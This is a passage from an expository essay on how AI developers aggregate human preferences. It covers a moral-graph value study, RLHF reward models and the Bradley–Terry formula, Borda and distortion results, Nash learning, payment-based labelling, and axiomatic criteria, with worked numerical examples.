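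GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This may be because the first makes clear what was important about the second or balances it against something else. When a majority agreed that a story showed a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

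To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If participants judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, some of A's support passes to C. A value can therefore do well because it improves on other respected values, even if few people voted for it directly. Women who said they had had or considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they counted only direct votes. They take this as evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand.

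About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. These answers suggest that the participants would accept the result as legitimate, but they can't show that the values at the top are wiser.

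The judgements about wisdom are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of participants. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write all the stories and instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In the jury theorem's terms, the stories are a common cause that could mislead hundreds of people in the same direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to write an equally convincing story about a person who moves in the opposite direction. The evidence about expertise is also limited, because it concerns one value and one question, and it assumes that women who have faced the decision know best how to advise someone else about it.

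The graph contained only one small cycle, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. They expect cycles where people's interests conflict and no wiser value can balance them. They suggest that developers could then build separate systems for different people or hold a vote.

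## How AI systems learn values from human comparisons

Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed people about their values, but most developers ask for much less. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a language model writes two replies to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any reply. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

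The Bradley–Terry model connects choices with scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the reward model gives A and B the same score, it predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the prediction rises to 73 per cent, and if A scores 3 points higher, to 95 per cent. Developers adjust the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Like Thurstone's scaling of crimes, this turns the share of people who prefer one thing to another into a distance between the two.

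### What the scores leave open

Because the formula depends only on the gap between two scores, we can add 5 to both without changing any prediction. We can also add a different number to the scores for each prompt, since people only compare replies to the same prompt. If a poem scores 7 and an answer about a rash scores 4, the poem isn't necessarily better. A negative score doesn't mean a reply is bad either, because the scale has no natural zero.

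The unit comes from how consistently people choose. A gap of 1 means people pick the better reply about 2.7 times as often as the worse one. This resembles Edgeworth's idea of counting noticeable steps and has a similar weakness. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of replies. In one pair, the replies differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one reply gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose correctly in both cases, so the model will score the two improvements as equally large.

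Developers also rarely have the shares the formula needs. Most datasets contain only one comparison of any two replies, and a single choice can't show whether people would make it 60 or 95 per cent of the time. The reward model has to estimate this from comparisons of similar replies. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that this works to some extent, because a model that gives similar replies similar scores can learn something about the strength of preferences from choices alone. It suggests that RLHF would probably work less well if the scores carried no such information. But even with a perfect record of how often people choose each reply, the medical advice and the spelling mistake would still come out equal.

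### One score for two kinds of user

Pooling choices from different people creates a further problem. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer reply A to reply B by 3 units, and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 10. Each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The first group picks A 95.3 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.572,

or about 57 per cent of comparisons. The reward model gives A a score about 0.29 higher than B's. Yet the average user is better off with B, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units.

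The strength of the second group's preference hardly affects the result, because people who already pick B nearly every time can't show a stronger preference through their choices. If they preferred B by 3 units instead of 10, A would win 59 per cent of comparisons. If they preferred it by 1,000, A would still win 57 per cent.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that when the differences between replies follow a normal distribution, a reward model trained in the standard way learns a weighted average of users' utilities. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs of replies she might see, where p is her probability of picking the first reply. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair on which she is undecided and about 0.01 for one where she is 99 per cent likely to pick one reply. So the users with the most at stake, or the best-informed opinions,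 get the least weight.

The last step of training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard theory, which Halpern and colleagues set out, the trained model writes a reply with a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(k × score),

where k is higher when developers allow more drift. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the gap of 0.29 makes it write A 57 per cent of the time when k is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when k is 10.

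This example assumes that a unit means the same for both groups. But the second group may be more decisive, so that 10 of their units are worth only 2 of the first group's. A is then better on average, by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. As with Bob's doubled numbers, this rescaling wouldn't change anyone's choices, so the shared unit has to come from something other than those choices.

### The vote inside the reward model

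When developers use one score for everyone, they also choose a rule for aggregating preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each reply, this rule is the Borda count, which ranks replies by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each reply equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking replies by score also ranks them by actual win rate. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers make this choice even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

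We can check this with the five citizens from the earlier Borda example. Three rank the valley first, the clinic second and the resort third, and two rank the clinic first, the resort second and the valley third. If they always choose according to their rankings and every pair comes up equally often, the clinic wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, the valley 60 per cent and the resort 20 per cent. The clinic's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than the valley's, so the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer the clinic to the valley, when only 40 per cent do.

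The Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable, which can help when a system has to serve everyone. Critics think it rewards bland replies over distinctive ones. Developers may also switch to another rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace people's answers on each pair with the majority's view. The reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, and the valley ranks first.

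Near-copies can change the result too, as they did when the flat's second workshop plan differed only in the colour of its shelves. Suppose the language model writes four versions of the clinic proposal, and people pick between those versions at random. Each version now wins only 58 per cent of its comparisons, because it is often compared with another version. The valley still wins 60 per cent and takes first place. Giving less weight to replies that have many close neighbours can help, but someone then has to decide how alike two replies must be to count as close.

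### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far below the best possible average utility such training can leave users. A method's distortion is the best average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility of the system the method produces, calculated for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means users may get as little as half of it. The figures are for unlimited comparisons, so they don't reflect a shortage of data.

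Their users each follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably users pick what is better for them. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

To see why, suppose β is 5, about 20 per cent of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. A then wins half its comparisons against each alternative, and the alternatives win half of theirs against one another, so nobody could pick out A from the data. Yet A's average utility is about 0.2, two and a half times the others' average of about 0.08.

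Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It drops the scores and looks for a way of replying that no alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons on average. If one reply beats every other, the system always gives that reply. If majority preferences form a cycle, as Cora's, Dan's and Eve's did, it chooses each of the three options equally often. The table gives the guarantees when developers set no limit on drift.

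| β | How often a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices show which reply is better but not by how much. The worst case for RLHF is greater than D and at most D squared. For large β, it is at least roughly β, about twice the figure for Nash learning.

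RLHF does much worse once developers limit drift, as they do in practice. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and is unbounded for some ways of choosing which replies to compare. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. The proof uses three replies, A, B and C. Suppose β is 10 and 999 of 1,000 users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the last user values only B. If C appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they did against C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because the last user prefers it to C, so B gets the higher score. If the original model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift keeps C rare, training pushes the model towards B, although A has about a hundred times the average utility.

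That case depends on a huge mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. Mismatches can occur in practice, though. They note that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' choices, also fits Bradley–Terry scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

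Nash learning also picks A in the earlier example, even though 40 per cent of users strongly prefer B, because with only two replies it chooses whichever wins more comparisons. If we divide the utilities in that example by 10 to fit them between 0 and 1, and set β to 10, A averages 0.18 and B averages 0.4. The distortion is about 2.2, well within the guarantee of 5.

These results rely on a common scale that the comparisons don't supply. With utilities between 0 and 1, nobody's gain can count for more than 1, and with a shared β, two users who choose equally reliably have the same amount at stake. Gölz and colleagues point out that their limit on utilities is weaker than the rules in earlier work, such as giving everyone the same range. It lets one user care less than another about everything. Without a limit of this kind, a single user's enormous stake could make the distortion infinite.

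A ratio of averages is also meaningful only if utility has a true zero. In the example where A's average is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08, suppose we replace each utility u with (u + 1)/2 and double β to 10. Everyone makes the same choices as before and the assumptions still hold, but the averages become 0.60 and 0.54, and the loss shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to 1.11.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) fixes the scale differently. It treats each user's utility as a weighted sum of a reply's features, with both the weights and the features normalised to 1. The guarantees depend on the number of features instead of the number of replies, so adding a duplicate reply doesn't weaken them. But the paper again assumes something about people, that everyone's weights are equal in size, which no one could verify from people's choices.

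### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the most preferred model from data that record only which reply is better, so they propose collecting different data. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical answer and another improves the wording of a letter. Two developers agree about which reply to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the letter. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method must give both developers the same model, and one of them will not get the model they prefer.

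The result holds even for a single developer who has to trade off one prompt against another, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between users. It applies only to comparisons of replies to the same prompt. Comparing whole models would reveal which one a developer preferred, but Whitfill and Slocum note that such a judgement might take a person weeks.

Five labellers stated the most they would happily pay to get the better of two replies instead of the worse one. They made more than 25,000 of these judgements and said each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. Training then makes the gap between the two replies' scores as close as possible to the stated amount, instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula.

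On pairs kept out of training, a model trained with payment data predicted payments with 55.92 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. So the payments contained a learnable pattern that choices alone didn't reveal. But the test favours the new method, because it scores both models on predicting payments and only one was trained on them. It also can't show that the payments reflect how much an improvement matters.

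A better test compared both methods with labellers' own preferences between two models that differed on only three prompts. Over 401 trials, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time and training on choices 83 per cent. Payments gave the better result in most of the 48 trials where the methods disagreed. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller than it appears. When they trained a full chatbot with each method, the two chatbots produced the preferred reply about equally often. The chatbot trained on payments did better where the stated payments were large, by 57 to 53 per cent, and worse on style.

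Money solves the problem only under assumptions that suit the researchers' purpose better than they suit a population of users. The researchers say they are optimising one preference, the developer's, rather than combining different people's preferences, so the five labellers provide five measurements of the same thing. They also assume that utility rises linearly with money, so that a tenth dollar is worth as much as the first. That is reasonable for one person and a few dollars, but what people offer also depends on how much money they have.

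The labellers didn't actually pay, and for some judgements in the dataset they compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. To put everything on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's figures by the standard deviation of those figures. If all five labellers are estimating the same developer's preference, this corrects for one of them thinking in cents and another in tens of dollars. But each training pair went to only one labeller, so someone who happened to receive many dangerous medical answers would rightly give widely varying figures, and dividing would wrongly shrink them.

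When the labellers represent different people, dividing by the standard deviation becomes the equal-variance rule that failed to settle Ann and Bob's dispute. Using it means deciding that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose the 60 per cent would pay 3 dollars each for A and the 40 per cent would pay 10 each for B. B wins if the payments are added up as they stand. But if the second group outbids the first by the same ratio on every other pair, dividing makes the 3 and the 10 equal, and A wins by 60 to 40. This may be a useful correction if the second group is richer, but if it cares more, dividing removes the information the payments were meant to provide.

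### Methods for users who differ

Other researchers keep the easily collected comparisons and look for conditions under which they are enough. Aouad and colleagues change how the reward model is trained. Standard training penalises a confident wrong prediction more than a less confident one. Their sign estimator counts only how many choices the scores predict correctly, which pushes the scores to match the majority choice on each pair.

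This method ranks replies correctly by average utility if users differ symmetrically, so that for everyone who values a reply more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. The user in the middle then has the average preference, and the majority agrees with her. The method doesn't have to measure how strongly anyone feels, but average utility still requires a unit shared across users. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated users modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry. Its scores ranked 8 per cent of pairs differently from the population's average preferences, compared with 12 per cent for standard training.

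The 60 and 40 per cent in our example are not symmetric, so the sign estimator picks A, as standard training does. Cases like this matter most when a reply mildly pleases many people and badly hurts a few, because the majority prefers that reply whether the harm is slight or severe.

Developers could also ask each person to make a second comparison. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of user exist and how common each is. A developer could then favour a reply that everyone likes fairly well over a divisive one. Researchers have also used how long people take to choose as a sign of how strongly they feel, but List's objection to outward signs applies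 here, since a slow reader may care as much as a fast one.

An AI system may face fewer trade-offs if it can give different people different replies. Suppose half of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats all users alike gives an average value of 0.5, but a system that can distinguish the two groups can give everyone 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for groups that may overlap, such as students and people who write in Spanish. Within every group, no fixed way of replying would win many more comparisons against the learned policy than it loses.

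That guarantee requires no assumption about anyone's utility. Brodkey and colleagues turn it into a guarantee about average utility only by assuming, as Gölz and colleagues do, that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone shares one β. Each group's average utility is then within the factor D of what its own best fixed policy would achieve. This doesn't require weighing one group's gain against another's loss, but within a group, one member's gain can still offset another's loss.

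They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means it got roughly 93 per cent of what its own best fixed choice would have given it, instead of 78 per cent. These figures rest on the assumption that one drinker's 4 is as good as another's. Coffee also suits the method because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else, whereas a hospital that uses an AI system to allocate kidneys can't give each group of patients its preferred policy.

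Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such shared decisions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They show how to find the system with the highest total utility if each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. Someone must first choose how much each person's utility counts toward the total. Two of the other rules they consider don't use strength of preference, so nobody gains from exaggerating it. Under one, the system takes a vote on each decision it faces. Under the other, it draws one person at random and follows her preferences.

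They also maximise total utility subject to a limit on how much any person may lose, relative to choosing between the options at random. A rule that nobody may lose more than 2 units needs a common unit of utility, whereas a rule that nobody may lose at all would not, because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses.

The table shows the results of these methods when 60 per cent prefer A by 3 and 40 per cent prefer B by 10.

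| Method | Result | What it assumes about different people | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | A | One person's choice counts as much as another's | Measuring how strongly each person feels |
| Nash learning | A | The same; its utility guarantee adds a 0–1 scale and a shared β | Giving each reply a single score |
| Sign estimator | A | A shared unit and symmetric differences | Measuring how strongly each person feels |
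| Group-wise learning, if the two groups are known | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Comparable utilities within each group, for its utility guarantee | Weighing one group against another |
| One person drawn at random | A with a 60% chance | An equal chance for each person | Comparing gains and losses |
| Stated payments | B | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | Inferring strength from how reliably people choose |
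| Payments divided by standard deviation | A, if the 40% pay more in proportion on every pair | Everyone's stakes vary equally | Treating dollars as equal |

### Choosing a rule by its axioms

A developer who distrusts all these scales can judge a method by the conditions it meets instead of the utility it produces. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study two conditions that use only rankings. Pareto optimality applies Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences to scores. Majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking without cycles, the scores give the same ranking.

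The Borda count always meets the first condition, but a trained reward model may not. It computes every reply's score from the same features, so it can't set each score separately, and improving one can make another worse. In an example based on one by Hollender and Kraiczy, a single user rates replies on accuracy and warmth and gives warmth twice the weight.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Her utility |
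|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

She slightly prefers C to B. Suppose the reward model can give the two features only a limited total weight. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others almost entirely in accuracy, so training puts nearly all the weight on accuracy. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, the reverse of her preference. When several users disagree, their conflicting choices can limit the weights in much the same way.

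Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist even with more flexible reward models, including those whose scores depend on features through polynomials of any fixed degree or through certain small neural networks. For simple weighted sums, they could restore Pareto optimality in an idealised setting, where comparisons differ by equal amounts and spread evenly in every direction, but majority consistency could still fail. They propose choosing more carefully which replies people compare, which a developer controls but an election organiser usually doesn't.

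A developer can also treat principles, rather than people, as the voters. Some developers have a system or its annotators judge replies by written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply that is both more helpful and less harmful than another should clearly score higher, and unanimity is far more likely among three principles than among thousands of people. When the principles conflict, their rankings don't show how much helpfulness is worth a given risk of harm, so the developer has to compare amounts of two values instead of the utilities of two people.
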